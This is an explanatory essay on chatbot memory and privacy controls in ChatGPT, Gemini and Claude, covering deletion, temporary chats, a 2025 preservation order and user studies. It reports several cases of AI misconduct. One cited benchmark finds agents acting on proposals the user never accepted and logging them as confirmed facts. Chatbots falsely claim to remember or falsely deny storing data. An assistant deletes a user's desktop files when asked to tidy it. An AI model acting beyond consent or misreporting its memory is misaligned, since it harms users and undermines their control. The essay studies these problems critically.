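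A chatbot's memory does the most harm when people ask for a second opinion. They want a judgement that doesn't depend on the previous discussion, and in 2023 a new chat provided one, at least if the question was neutral. One donated memory reads "The user has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life." If this man opens a new chat and asks whether he should leave a secure job, he may not realise that the context already contains a reason to encourage him. Dash and colleagues warn that adapting replies to a user's stated beliefs could create a conversational filter bubble, in which people mostly hear their own views repeated.

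Finding out how much one such entry would change the answer requires a test. Garimella proposes giving a chatbot different invented memories, asking the same questions and comparing the replies. A user can do a rough version by putting the question to a chatbot they have never used before.

A chatbot's memory can help when the right answer would be different for a stranger who typed the same message. The location of a photo and the flaws in a business plan are the same whoever asks, so anything memory adds to those answers is more likely to do harm than good. The right painkiller depends on the person, so Daniel would want a chatbot to take his own illnesses into account. His only mistake was telling it about someone else's illnesses.

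### Suggestions the user ignored

Memory can also retain the chatbot's own ideas. Suppose an assistant that handles someone's email offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. The user moves on to another task without replying. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it, because the user never agreed to the offer.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether assistants can tell the difference. The test has 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, set in invented histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. The user accepts the proposal in one version and ignores it in another. An assistant scores a point only if it acts in the first case and asks in the second, so one that always asks scores zero.

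The researchers tried four language models with four memory systems, and no combination scored above 0.23 out of 1. Giving the models the complete history didn't solve the problem, since the best score was then 0.14. They also measured how much an ignored proposal affects behaviour, by calculating

P(acts | proposal ignored) − P(acts | no proposal made).

With the full history in the context, the difference ranged from 0.23 to 0.44 across models. The assistant became much more likely to act on the suggestion just by having made it, even though the user had never responded.

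The test also covered Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents with their own memory. When these agents kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and the underlying model. These percentages cover only kept proposals, so they don't show how often an ignored proposal gets into memory. Turning memory on had a smaller but still clear effect on behaviour, with the agents acting on ignored proposals more often by 4 to 14 percentage points.

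The histories were synthetic and the actions simulated, so no real user lost a sales pitch they wanted. Real conversations are also less clear-cut. In WildChat, users didn't respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and implicitly accepted another 41.3%, going along without saying yes. People often accept each other's suggestions this way, and an assistant that demanded an explicit yes to everything would be exhausting. But the agents responded to implicit acceptance and silence in much the same way, which suggests that they didn't detect the difference.

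Chen, Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a ledger that records who proposed what, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The software checks this ledger before any consequential action. With one of the memory systems, unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for one model and from 44% to 8% for another. Even so, the two models got only 36% and 51% of the matched pairs right.

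Someone whose assistant can act for them therefore shouldn't rely on silence or a new chat to turn down an offer. Replying "No, keep asking me" takes a few seconds and leaves an explicit refusal in the record. A chatbot that only writes text can do less damage, but it might still respond as if the user follows a diet it once recommended.

### Unwelcome surprises and welcome recall

Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT had stored, an experience communication researchers call a negative expectancy violation. They strongly wanted to see and control more of what it stored.

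These interviewees were surprised by what ChatGPT had stored, even though they also described its memory as unforgetting. Someone can believe that a chatbot never forgets and still be surprised to read a particular remark they made. Some of them may also have formed that belief only when they saw what it had stored. Jarin and colleagues cite *Relational gains, privacy strains*, which is by the same four researchers and has the same conference and page count as this study. It is probably the same study under another title, not a second set of interviews that supports the first.

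People who are surprised by what a chatbot remembers can still want it to have a memory. The same interviewees thought that ChatGPT's memory, like a person's, helped to build a relationship. The Tulane University students who kept ChatGPT Plus thought it was worth $20 a month to have a chatbot that knew them. Zhang and colleagues also found that users want the efficiency and tailored answers that memory allows, even though they worry about what it collects.

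Memory has clear benefits for everyday work. OpenAI gives the examples of a user whose preferred tone and format carry over to each new blog post, and a programmer who doesn't have to name their programming language again. Both would consider it a fault if ChatGPT forgot these details in a new chat. They would lose a few minutes every time, while an unwanted memory spoils an answer only occasionally. This is a reasonable argument for having memory on by default, although some of the spoiled answers may be about serious matters such as medicine.

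People disagree about whether a chatbot should remember emotional conversations, and the same person may want different things on different days. One participant in the study by Zheng and colleagues said that after venting, "I wouldn't want similar topics to be brought up in our next interaction." Another wanted to connect the chatbot to a mood journal, with a calendar that would show excerpts from past conversations beside each day's mood, so that they could return to a bad day.

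*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, reports that they associate well-judged recall with immersion. "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed," one of them said. The study also treats a user's attempt to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far they expect memory to reach. On this view, restarting a chat after an argument is a fairly clear sign that the user doesn't expect the companion to bring the argument up again.

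The hint is often ambiguous, though. One person opens a new chat to get an opinion from a chatbot that knows nothing about them, while another wants to continue the same story after the old chat became too long. Willison wanted users to be able to make the distinction themselves. He imagined a chatbot playing a pangolin that taught him woodworking over many conversations with shared memory, without the pangolin appearing in his work chats. In August 2025, OpenAI released a very similar feature called "Project-only memory".

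## Deleting, switching off and temporary chats

Suppose Helen told ChatGPT in March that her neurologist had diagnosed her with epilepsy, and asked whether she could still drive. She uploaded the neurologist's letter for ChatGPT to explain. She had also connected her Gmail account, which contains the appointment emails. In October she has to share her screen with her manager while ChatGPT helps them plan a team outing, and she doesn't want it to suggest a place near a station "because you can't drive".

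Helen may want ChatGPT to stop mentioning the diagnosis, or she may want OpenAI to stop storing it. These aims need different controls, and people make privacy mistakes when they assume that achieving one also achieves the other.

### One diagnosis in ChatGPT

If Helen deletes the chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). But ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so if it had saved "User has epilepsy", it can still use that memory. The neurologist's letter may still be in Library, where ChatGPT keeps files, and the emails are still in Gmail. Similarly, after Jarin and colleagues deleted their test chats, they found that ChatGPT still had most of the health details.

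OpenAI has a reasonable case for storing memories separately from chats. Someone who clears a year of old recipes out of the sidebar may still want ChatGPT to remember that they're vegetarian. But a person who deletes a single chat about epilepsy probably wants ChatGPT to forget the subject too, and in both cases deleting the chat leaves any saved memories in place.

Helen could instead delete only the saved memory and keep the chat for its useful advice about driving. ChatGPT then stops using that memory, but the chat still mentions epilepsy, and chat-history memory can pick it up from there. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to check the memory summary, their other chats (including archived ones), Library and any connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days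 for safety and debugging.

If Helen's account has a memory summary that includes the diagnosis, she can delete it there. If the diagnosis isn't listed, ChatGPT may still remember it, because OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. A diagnosis might well count as unsuitable. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply is more helpful because it can lead her to the chat, file or email that a personal remark came from, though that list can also be incomplete.

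The option "Don't mention this again" sounds like what Helen needs for the meeting. It makes future mentions of the diagnosis less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't delete the chat or the letter, so anyone who opens her account can still read them. If she chose this option to remove the diagnosis, she would also see fewer signs that it was still there.

Turning memory off is more dependable for the meeting. OpenAI still allows limited use of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations, but a team outing is unlikely to be one. Helen's chats remain, though, and if she turns memory on again the next day, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, including one of the diagnosis, without her typing it again. "Delete and turn off memory" also deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but it still leaves past chats in place.

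Some accounts have a separate switch called "Reference chat history". When a user turns it off, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Saved memories stay, so ChatGPT could still use the item about epilepsy.

A temporary chat can't remove anything Helen has already told ChatGPT, but it would have prevented most of the problem in March. Temporary chats create no memories, don't appear in the history and aren't used for training. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

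If Helen uses a temporary chat to plan the outing, she has to choose "Unpersonalized" before she sends the first message, because she can't change the setting afterwards. A "Personalized" temporary chat can use existing memories and custom instructions, so it could mention her epilepsy in front of her manager. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, even if it began without personalisation. If her account settings allow it, ChatGPT can then use the chat for memory and OpenAI can use it for training.

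Temporary chats used to be simpler. BGR's *How To Use ChatGPT's Newest Feature* quoted OpenAI as saying, when ChatGPT's memory was new, that they "won't use memory". In April 2025, OpenAI was still recommending them to people who wanted a conversation without memory. Someone who learned that rule could easily miss the new choice.

The forum request *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats* also describes temporary chats as neither using nor creating memory, which may have been correct when it was posted. It asks for chats that work this way but stay in the history. ChatGPT's locked chats now provide part of this. New messages in a locked chat don't personalise regular chats, but the locked chat can use existing memory. If the user permanently unlocks it, the whole conversation may become available to memory.

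### The same actions in Gemini and Claude

In Gemini, deleting the chat would do more of what Helen expects. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. But if she had typed "Remember that I can't drive", Gemini would have stored that in a separate list of saved information, and she would have to delete it there. Deleting the chat also wouldn't remove any public link to it that she had shared with her sister, or any copy that human reviewers had examined.

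Feedback can undo some of the protection a user has chosen. If Helen turns off Keep Activity but sends feedback on a reply, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats and keeps the reviewed material for up to three years. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years. A thumbs-down on an answer about epilepsy can therefore keep the conversation stored for much longer than leaving the answer unrated.

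Claude would save the diagnosis to memory only if Helen had turned on "Include sensitive topics in memory". Deleting the chat would then not remove the diagnosis from memory. She could delete that memory, or turn off the setting, which deletes all the sensitive items Claude has saved.

Claude users can also pause or reset memory. Pausing keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them, while resetting permanently deletes them. Conversations held during a pause stay out of memory after the user turns it back on, but in ChatGPT, a conversation held while memory was off can contribute to memory later if it is still in the history.

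Claude users can also turn memory off for a single chat, which is what the person who posted the forum request wanted from ChatGPT. But Anthropic notes that Claude can still find such a chat when it searches past conversations. If Helen had a paid plan and asked about epilepsy with memory off, Claude could still retrieve the discussion in a later chat. An incognito chat, Claude's version of a temporary chat, would prevent this.

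Incognito chats don't use existing memory, but they can use the preferences in a user's profile, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. If Helen had written in her profile that she has epilepsy and wants designs without flashing images, Claude could still refer to that. Unlike ChatGPT's temporary chats, an incognito chat can't become a regular one, so she couldn't add the chat to her history by mistake.

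| Question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting a chat remove what memory took from it? | Not if ChatGPT made a separate saved memory | Yes, but not information the user asked Gemini to save | No |
| How long may the provider keep the chat after that? | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if human reviewers have examined it | Up to 30 days, or two years if automated systems flag it as breaking the rules |
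| How long may it keep a temporary chat? | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days by default |

These periods apply to ordinary personal accounts, and legal duties can extend them.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a legal duty of this kind affected most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, asked the court to make the company keep conversations that might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on.

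The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software, unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI stored nothing. The wording seems to include temporary chats, since OpenAI would otherwise have deleted those too.

In June 2025, someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation about a diagnosis would have seen it disappear from the sidebar as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI said it could use the data only to meet legal obligations, so the copy could not shape ChatGPT's replies or be used for training.

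OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge signed on 9 October, TechRound reported. OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held because of the order, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

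On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September. The data probably goes back to April because OpenAI has a 30-day deletion period, so chats users deleted in the second half of April could still have been on its servers when the order arrived. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and calls it baseless, but its account of when the order ended matches press reports.

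OpenAI's usual promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal requirements. That exception came to cover nearly every personal account for four months. A user who had read it could reasonably have assumed it would apply only to a few suspects in criminal cases.

This order is easy to confuse with a separate demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI was resisting in November 2025. Those conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Since OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, the sample presumably contained mainly chats that users had kept. Deleting a sensitive conversation early would probably have kept it out.

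Willison (2025) noted in June that many people think OpenAI trains on everything users type, whatever it has promised them. He argued that OpenAI's resistance to the order was evidence against this. The evidence is modest, because a company can have other reasons to fight an expensive order that worries its customers. But the belief is also a problem in itself, since someone who thinks none of the controls work has no reason to use them.

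### Where users think their data goes

Deleting a chat seems final to a user who imagines that the data exists only in the chat. The closest evidence that users imagine this comes from *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to book a hotel in New York with Gemini and with ChatGPT. Participants used a shared lab account and made-up personal details, and the researchers stopped them just before they submitted the booking. Participants then drew a diagram of where their data had gone and explained it aloud.

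All 21 participants thought the data went from the user to ChatGPT and then to Expedia, the travel site whose plug-in searched for hotels. Nobody included OpenAI as a separate recipient, and 16 had no privacy concerns about ChatGPT. For Gemini, 12 of the 21 included Google in the flow of data. Four of these thought Gemini and Google were the same thing, while the other eight saw Google as a separate company behind the chatbot. The paper's table lists 20 participants with concerns about Gemini, but its text gives the figure as 14 of 15.

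Someone who doesn't think of OpenAI as involved has little reason to wonder what remains on its servers after they delete a chat. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and their task may have exaggerated how often people overlook OpenAI. Expedia was hard to miss because ChatGPT displayed its logo and sent people to its site to finish the booking. Some participants may also have thought that "ChatGPT" obviously included the company that runs it. And because the details in the task were invented, participants had less to worry about than Helen does.

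The researchers also asked participants what control they would like over their data. One wanted the chatbot to delete it automatically after the task. Another wanted to see which companies and databases had it and to be able to delete it at any time. A third wanted to decide how long the data would last, and mentioned how easy it is to delete cookies.

The comparison with cookies may explain why people expect so much from a delete button. A cookie is a small file in the user's own browser, so deleting it removes that copy. A chat is stored on the provider's servers, so pressing delete asks the provider to remove it. The provider may do so promptly, but the user can't check whether it has.

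*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* studied a similar problem in 2023 through interviews with 19 users and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. Participants weighed privacy against useful answers and were pessimistic about getting both. Wang and colleagues recount their belief that "you can't have it both ways". The 2023 study blamed both users' mistaken mental models and dark patterns, interface designs that steer people away from choices they might prefer.

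ChatGPT's settings at the time partly justified this pessimism. A single switch controlled both chat history and training, so anyone who used it to refuse training also lost their history. OpenAI has since separated the two, but users who remember the old switch may still allow training because they think refusing would mean losing their chats.

### Users' mistakes and confusing controls

Users can misunderstand a control because they were careless or because of the control itself. One way to tell which is to ask whether a careful person who read the label would still misunderstand the control. The answers in the last column are judgements, since no study has tested these labels with users.

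| Belief about ChatGPT | What happens | Would a careful person get it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "I turned memory off, so OpenAI has deleted my chats" | The chats stay in the history | Probably not |
| "I turned memory off, so OpenAI won't train on my chats" | Training has its own switch | Probably not, if they have seen that switch |
| "I deleted the chat, so ChatGPT has forgotten it" | A saved memory may remain | Yes |
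| "It isn't in my memory summary, so ChatGPT doesn't know it" | The summary is incomplete | Yes |
| "A temporary chat knows nothing about me" | It can use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" | Yes, if they overlook the choice |
| "Nobody keeps a temporary chat" | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Yes |

The first two beliefs confuse memory with retention and training. Users are partly responsible for this confusion, because "memory" is a fair label for what that switch controls, but the processes do overlap. If training is on, OpenAI may use what ChatGPT remembers about a user as well as the chats themselves. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep their chats in its training systems for up to five years, after removing identifying information. Deleting a chat later keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from models Anthropic has already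 trained.

Even technology publications have described these controls incorrectly. Make Tech Easier's *Google Gemini Will Soon Remember Your Old Chats* said that turning off Gemini's use of past chats would stop it from "logging" old conversations, but logging depends on the Keep Activity setting. Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or forget) everything you've said* said that turning off chat history essentially means Google deletes conversations as soon as the user finishes them, but Google keeps them for 72 hours.

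Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory* advised people who didn't want Claude to remember a conversation to log in using their browser's Incognito mode. That mode stops the browser from keeping a record of the visit, but Claude still saves the chat to the account. The university had probably confused the browser mode with Claude's incognito chats. Anthropic made this mistake more likely by naming its feature after a familiar browser mode that does something else.

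The university also suggested deleting the conversation afterwards. This worked under Claude's earlier memory system, which removed a deleted chat's information from memory within 24 hours. The system that replaced it in 2026 keeps memories from deleted chats. A user who had learned to delete sensitive chats could go on doing so with no sign that this no longer removed the memories.

Anthropic's explanation of the change was hard to follow. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic wrote on its help page that "Claude's memory reflects changes to your conversations as they happen." A reader could easily take "changes" to include deletion, but in the next line Anthropic wrote that deleting a conversation would not remove the memories that came from it. By November, Anthropic had changed the first sentence to "Claude updates memory as you chat."

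## How an assistant should state what it retains

People who want to know whether a deleted chat has left a memory behind are more likely to ask the chatbot than to compare two versions of a help page. Unlike a help page, the chatbot can address their own case, such as an allergy or a letter, but the model often lacks the facts it needs to answer correctly.

### What an accurate answer contains

Suppose a user mentions a shellfish allergy and asks, "Will you remember that?" A complete answer covers what the model can use now, what will be available in the user's next chat, what the model can't determine about the provider's storage, and where the user can check.

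The model has good evidence only about what it can use now, which is the text in its context. It can't be sure what the next chat will contain, because that depends on what the product's software does after the reply and whether the user changes a setting. It has even less evidence about what is stored, since server logs, human review and legal orders normally leave no trace in the context. In June 2025, for example, ChatGPT could have told a user that OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days, and nothing in the conversation would have shown that a court order had suspended this.

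Users can check the rest of the answer if the assistant points them to a settings page. The assistant should use the page name supplied by the software, because menus can change after the model's training ends. It also shouldn't present the page as complete, since ChatGPT's memory summary and list of sources can both leave things out.

The assistant should include only what could change the user's next step, because repeating all of this after every message would be tedious. For example, someone who wants dinner tonight needs to know that the recipe avoids shellfish, while someone who asks whether they can safely paste in a friend's medical letter needs to know about storage and hardly cares whether the chatbot will recall the letter next week.

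### Why the model is a poor witness to its own memory

A model's training text can be out of date. It also contains conflicting descriptions of ChatGPT's memory: none in 2023, a list of saved items in 2024 and access to all past chats in 2025. The text may not indicate which description applies today. A company may also run the same model in its own app with different memory, or none.

The user's settings raise a problem that better training can't solve. Ana has memory on but nothing stored yet, and Ben has memory off. Both tell the chatbot about an allergy and ask whether it will know about it next time. If the software doesn't add the memory setting to the context, the model receives identical text from both, so the probability of every possible reply is also identical. Let a be the probability that it answers yes, b the probability that it answers no, and h the probability that it says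 it can't tell. Assuming that Ana's product will in fact store the allergy, the model misleads Ben with probability a and Ana with probability b, and

a + b = 1 − h.

If a model always gives a definite answer, its error rates for Ana and Ben add up to 100%, however capable it is. That total falls only if the model expresses uncertainty more often or the software gives it the setting.

Other clues in the context can show that a product has memory, but not that it lacks it. Stored facts about the user show that the product has memory, but if there are none, memory may be off or the product may have found nothing relevant to add. A tool for saving notes shows that the model can save something, but a missing tool doesn't show that the product will retain nothing, because ChatGPT now updates its summary between sessions. Asking the chatbot repeatedly is not much more reliable, since ChatGPT gave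 Jarin and colleagues inconsistent answers.

A chatbot can falsely claim to remember what a user has said, or falsely say that it won't. For example, a user asks, "You still have my diet, don't you?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, I have everything you told me," although its context contains nothing about the diet. The user then doesn't mention a shellfish allergy and gets a meal plan with prawns in it. Another user wants to talk about her sister's drinking and asks whether the chatbot will keep what she tells it. It replies, "No, every conversation starts from scratch," although memory is on. She describes the drinking in detail, and the product stores what she says.

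Lin observes that interfaces and training encourage chatbots to give "first-person, socially reassuring responses". If so, this tendency could produce both errors, because the reassuring answer is "yes" to the question about the diet and "no" to the question about the sister.

The false denial is often harder to put right. The user with the meal plan can mention the allergy again, but the woman can't take back what she has typed, and may not learn that the product stored it. A model without information about the memory setting can still usefully advise users to repeat any details that matter in the next conversation, and to leave out anything they don't want carried over.

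It is better for the software to put the current settings in the model's context. The description needs to be specific, since Tang and colleagues found that a few sentences about the runtime nearly halved failures in models without tools but still left many false promises to remember. Lin recommends that developers build memory in explicit layers that people can audit. This design would also help the model, because software that keeps a clear record of what it has stored can give the model that record.

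### Replies to four common requests

The replies below are proposals, and they assume that the software has told the model what the middle column describes.

| Request | What the model knows | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish" | The tool for saving memories has confirmed the save | "Saved: you're allergic to shellfish. You can check or delete this on your memory page. Please still mention it when you ask about food." |
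| The same | The product has no memory | "I'll avoid shellfish in this chat. A new chat won't include this, so you'll need to tell me again there." |
| The same | The product updates its memory between chats | "I'll avoid shellfish in this chat. The app may add this to your memory later, but I can't confirm that now, so please mention it again when it matters." |
| "What did we decide last week?" | Nothing from last week is in the context, and there is no search tool | "I can't see last week's chat. If it's in your history, paste in the part you need and I'll carry on from there." |
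| The same | Memory contains one related detail | "I have a note that you're disputing a £400 deduction, but nothing about what you decided. What was the decision?" |
| "Forget that" | The model has no tool for deleting memories | "I'll leave it out of the rest of this chat, but I can't delete it. To remove it, delete this chat and check your memory page as well." |
| "Delete that from your memory" | The tool for deleting memories has confirmed the deletion | "I've deleted the saved memory. This chat still mentions it, so delete the chat too if you don't want it to come up again." |
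| "Is this private?" | The model has no information about storage | "I can't see who has access to this chat or how long the company keeps it. Assume that it keeps a copy and that staff could read it. Your account's privacy page has the rules." |

"Saved" is a better reply than "Got it, I'll remember", which the model could write just to acknowledge the message. "Saved" also sounds less like a person, and Lin cites user studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk. The assistant asks the user to mention the allergy again because a product may store a fact and still not add it to the context when the user asks for a recipe.

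Maya's question about last week assumes that the chatbot took part in a decision and can recall it. If the product can search old chats, the model should search them before it answers, since telling her that it can't see them would be an over-refusal. If the search finds nothing, the model should say "I searched your past chats and didn't find it" rather than "You didn't tell me", because the search may have missed the chat or Maya may have deleted it. If memory holds only the £400 figure, the reply should give that figure and say that the note doesn't record a decision. Otherwise, the correct figure could lead her to trust an invented decision.

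"Forget that" can mean "never mind", "leave this out of your answer" or "delete it". Someone who says it after changing their mind about the font in a letter doesn't want the model to delete a stored note about their allergy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives a similar example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to clean it up. A model with a deletion tool should ask which meaning the user intends, unless the wording or the conversation makes it clear.

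The replies to "forget that" also use "it" instead of naming the fact. If Helen asks ChatGPT to forget her epilepsy, a reply that begins "I've deleted your epilepsy diagnosis" puts the word back on the screen and into the chat history.

The answer about privacy is deliberately pessimistic because the model doesn't know the terms of the account. A hospital or law firm may have an agreement under which the provider stores nothing, and its software could give the model more exact wording to use. If the software has told the model that a chat is temporary and won't create memories, the model could add that. It still shouldn't promise that the chat will stay private, since the provider decides who can read its copy.

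### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The announcement doesn't mention memory, but both changes are directly relevant when a user asks about last week's decision.

An earlier change, from September 2025, is of more limited use. OpenAI added principles for agents, which can take actions as well as write replies. An agent should act only within limits that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones. Permanently deleting a memory is irreversible, so the assistant should tell the user about it. Saving a memory is usually reversible, so an assistant could save an allergy without mentioning it and still comply with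 the disclosure rule. An assistant could also take "implicitly agreed" to include a user's silence, which is the mistake that Chen, Chen and colleagues measured.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change some of this behaviour. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec separates root-level rules, which apply everywhere, from defaults that users or developers can override. A chatbot in a travel company's app may therefore describe its memory according to the company's instructions as well as OpenAI's rules.

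OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave and gives people something concrete to question. People can judge a reply against those intentions, but measuring how often ChatGPT meets them requires tests like the one by Tang and colleagues.

A company may also be legally responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The same reasoning might apply if a customer reveals a diagnosis because a company's chatbot falsely told them it stores nothing, though that would be a different kind of claim.

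### Telling users in the chat or showing them in the interface

The Model Spec states that "Not all risks from AI can be mitigated through model behavior alone." Memory is one example, because the software that saves an item can confirm the save, while the model may not be able to. A "Memory updated" notice that appears only after a successful save is better evidence that something was saved than a sentence the model could have written without saving anything. This is one reason to put signals outside the chat, as O'Brien and colleagues also recommend.

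But users have to notice these signals, and most of the people whom Zhang, Ye and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had not noticed ChatGPT's. Even fewer people read information behind a link. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from Yahoo's website, where 0.3% of users read the privacy policy in 2002, and 1% after a public controversy about privacy. In an experiment with a made-up search engine, none of the 120 participants opened the privacy policy.

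A sentence in the chat is harder to miss than a notice in the interface, and it can answer the question the user has just asked. It also works in a voice conversation, when the user may not be looking at a screen. The two methods work best together if the software supplies the facts and the model puts them into words. For example, when a user asks the chatbot to remember an allergy, the model can write "Saved" once the tool has confirmed it, and the interface can show the stored item beside the reply with a delete button.

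### A trial of more prominent notices

Zhang and colleagues built and tested MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that shows a hard-to-miss pop-up to the left of the chat after each interaction. GPT-4o examines the user's messages in the current conversation and all stored memories, then lists the private information it can infer from them. The list can include things the user never stated. For example, several harmless remarks about working hours and stress may suggest that someone wants to leave their job.

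Items range in colour from blue for the least sensitive information to red for the most sensitive, and they look more solid when the model is more confident. Clicking an item shows the messages and memories behind the inference, with the words that support it highlighted. The user can then edit the messages, or edit or delete the memories.

Thirty-six people recruited on a campus (mean age 23.9) took part in a five-day trial. Each used three systems: MemoAnalyzer; an imitation of ChatGPT's memory with a page for managing it; and a system without memory, in which they copied earlier text across by hand. The tasks came from work, study and daily life, and each day's task built on the previous ones.

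On the fifth day, the researchers randomly chose 25 participants and had language models infer private information from their messages and memories. GPT-4o found 22.3% fewer items with MemoAnalyzer than with the imitation of ChatGPT, and 4.6% fewer than with the system without memory. The notices added little time. Tasks took an average of 460 seconds with MemoAnalyzer and 426 seconds with the imitation of ChatGPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent about 30 seconds managing their privacy with the plug-in and 24 seconds without it.

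In interviews, 29 of the 36 participants said the notices made them more aware of privacy, and 19 said they increasingly trusted the plug-in. One said brighter colours caught their attention more easily.

The reduction in private information is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for the comparisons using two large models, GPT-4o and Qwen-72B. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this big if the systems were equally good.) But its test statistics, F(2,48) = 4.35 and 4.45, correspond to p-values of about 0.02. For the much smaller Qwen-7B, it reports a p-value below 0.05, but its statistic of 2.67 corresponds to about 0.08.

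GPT-4o both chose the items in the notices and counted what was left. This favours MemoAnalyzer, because users were removing the kind of clue that GPT-4o picks up. The result with Qwen-72B, however, suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one model. The researchers had asked participants to disguise personal details, so participants had less at stake than they would in their own accounts. One participant said they used the same strategy for managing memories in the imitation of ChatGPT as in MemoAnalyzer, which may have made the two systems look more alike than they are.

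The trial counted private information and asked people how aware and in control they felt. Its main gap, for beliefs about memory, is that it didn't test whether they could correctly predict what a new chat would contain, so someone could become good at deleting red items and still think that memory is a form of training.

The trial also doesn't show how people respond to such notices over months. Clicks per task rose at first and then fell. Zhang and colleagues think they fell because participants had fewer privacy risks left to deal with. Participants may also have grown tired of the pop-up, and five days of paid sessions can't distinguish between these explanations.

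Repeated statements in the chat could be just as tiresome. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A reminder about memory at the end of every recipe would be such a caveat. A product could instead show a notice only for anything sensitive or surprising and record routine items, such as a preference for short answers, on the memory page. Claude similarly shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive.

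Another drawback of MemoAnalyzer is that it hides the source messages until the user clicks but always displays the information it inferred. If Helen shared her screen with her manager, the margin could show her diagnosis in red.

### When to bring up a memory

A chatbot also shows users some of what it retains when it mentions a memory unasked. *Before Bringing It Up* examines when people welcome this, using interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. The first six interviews were exploratory. The findings come from the other eight, which covered times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought up something about the user.

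Interviewees liked it when a companion used its memory to continue a shared activity. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating an earlier gesture. In both cases, the companion didn't announce that it remembered.

Accurate memories could also be unwelcome. While one user was happily singing karaoke, her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user asked for an iced drink to cool down and got a reminder to avoid cold things. A third wanted the companion to remember a passing mood for a week at most.

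The interviewees wanted different kinds of control. One would have found memory more acceptable if the companion asked before using it. Another preferred a memory store she could edit, so that she could mark items as outdated or wrong. These wishes are compatible, and nobody objected to being asked. But a sample of eight is too small to show whether most users would tolerate a question before every use.

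The researchers used the interviews to develop Reconsider, a long prompt on how a model should handle what it remembers about the user. For each stored item, the model checks whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user has permitted this use, whether it would improve the reply, why it belongs in the conversation now, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. A request for permission must be easy to decline and must not reveal the item.

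One test case shows how a chatbot can bring up a worry in a reply meant to be tactful. A user who had lost sleep over an exam said it had gone well and asked how to celebrate that night. With a short prompt, the DeepSeek model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing. With Reconsider, it mentioned only that some of the recent tension could ease, and suggested a good meal, an undemanding film or a walk.

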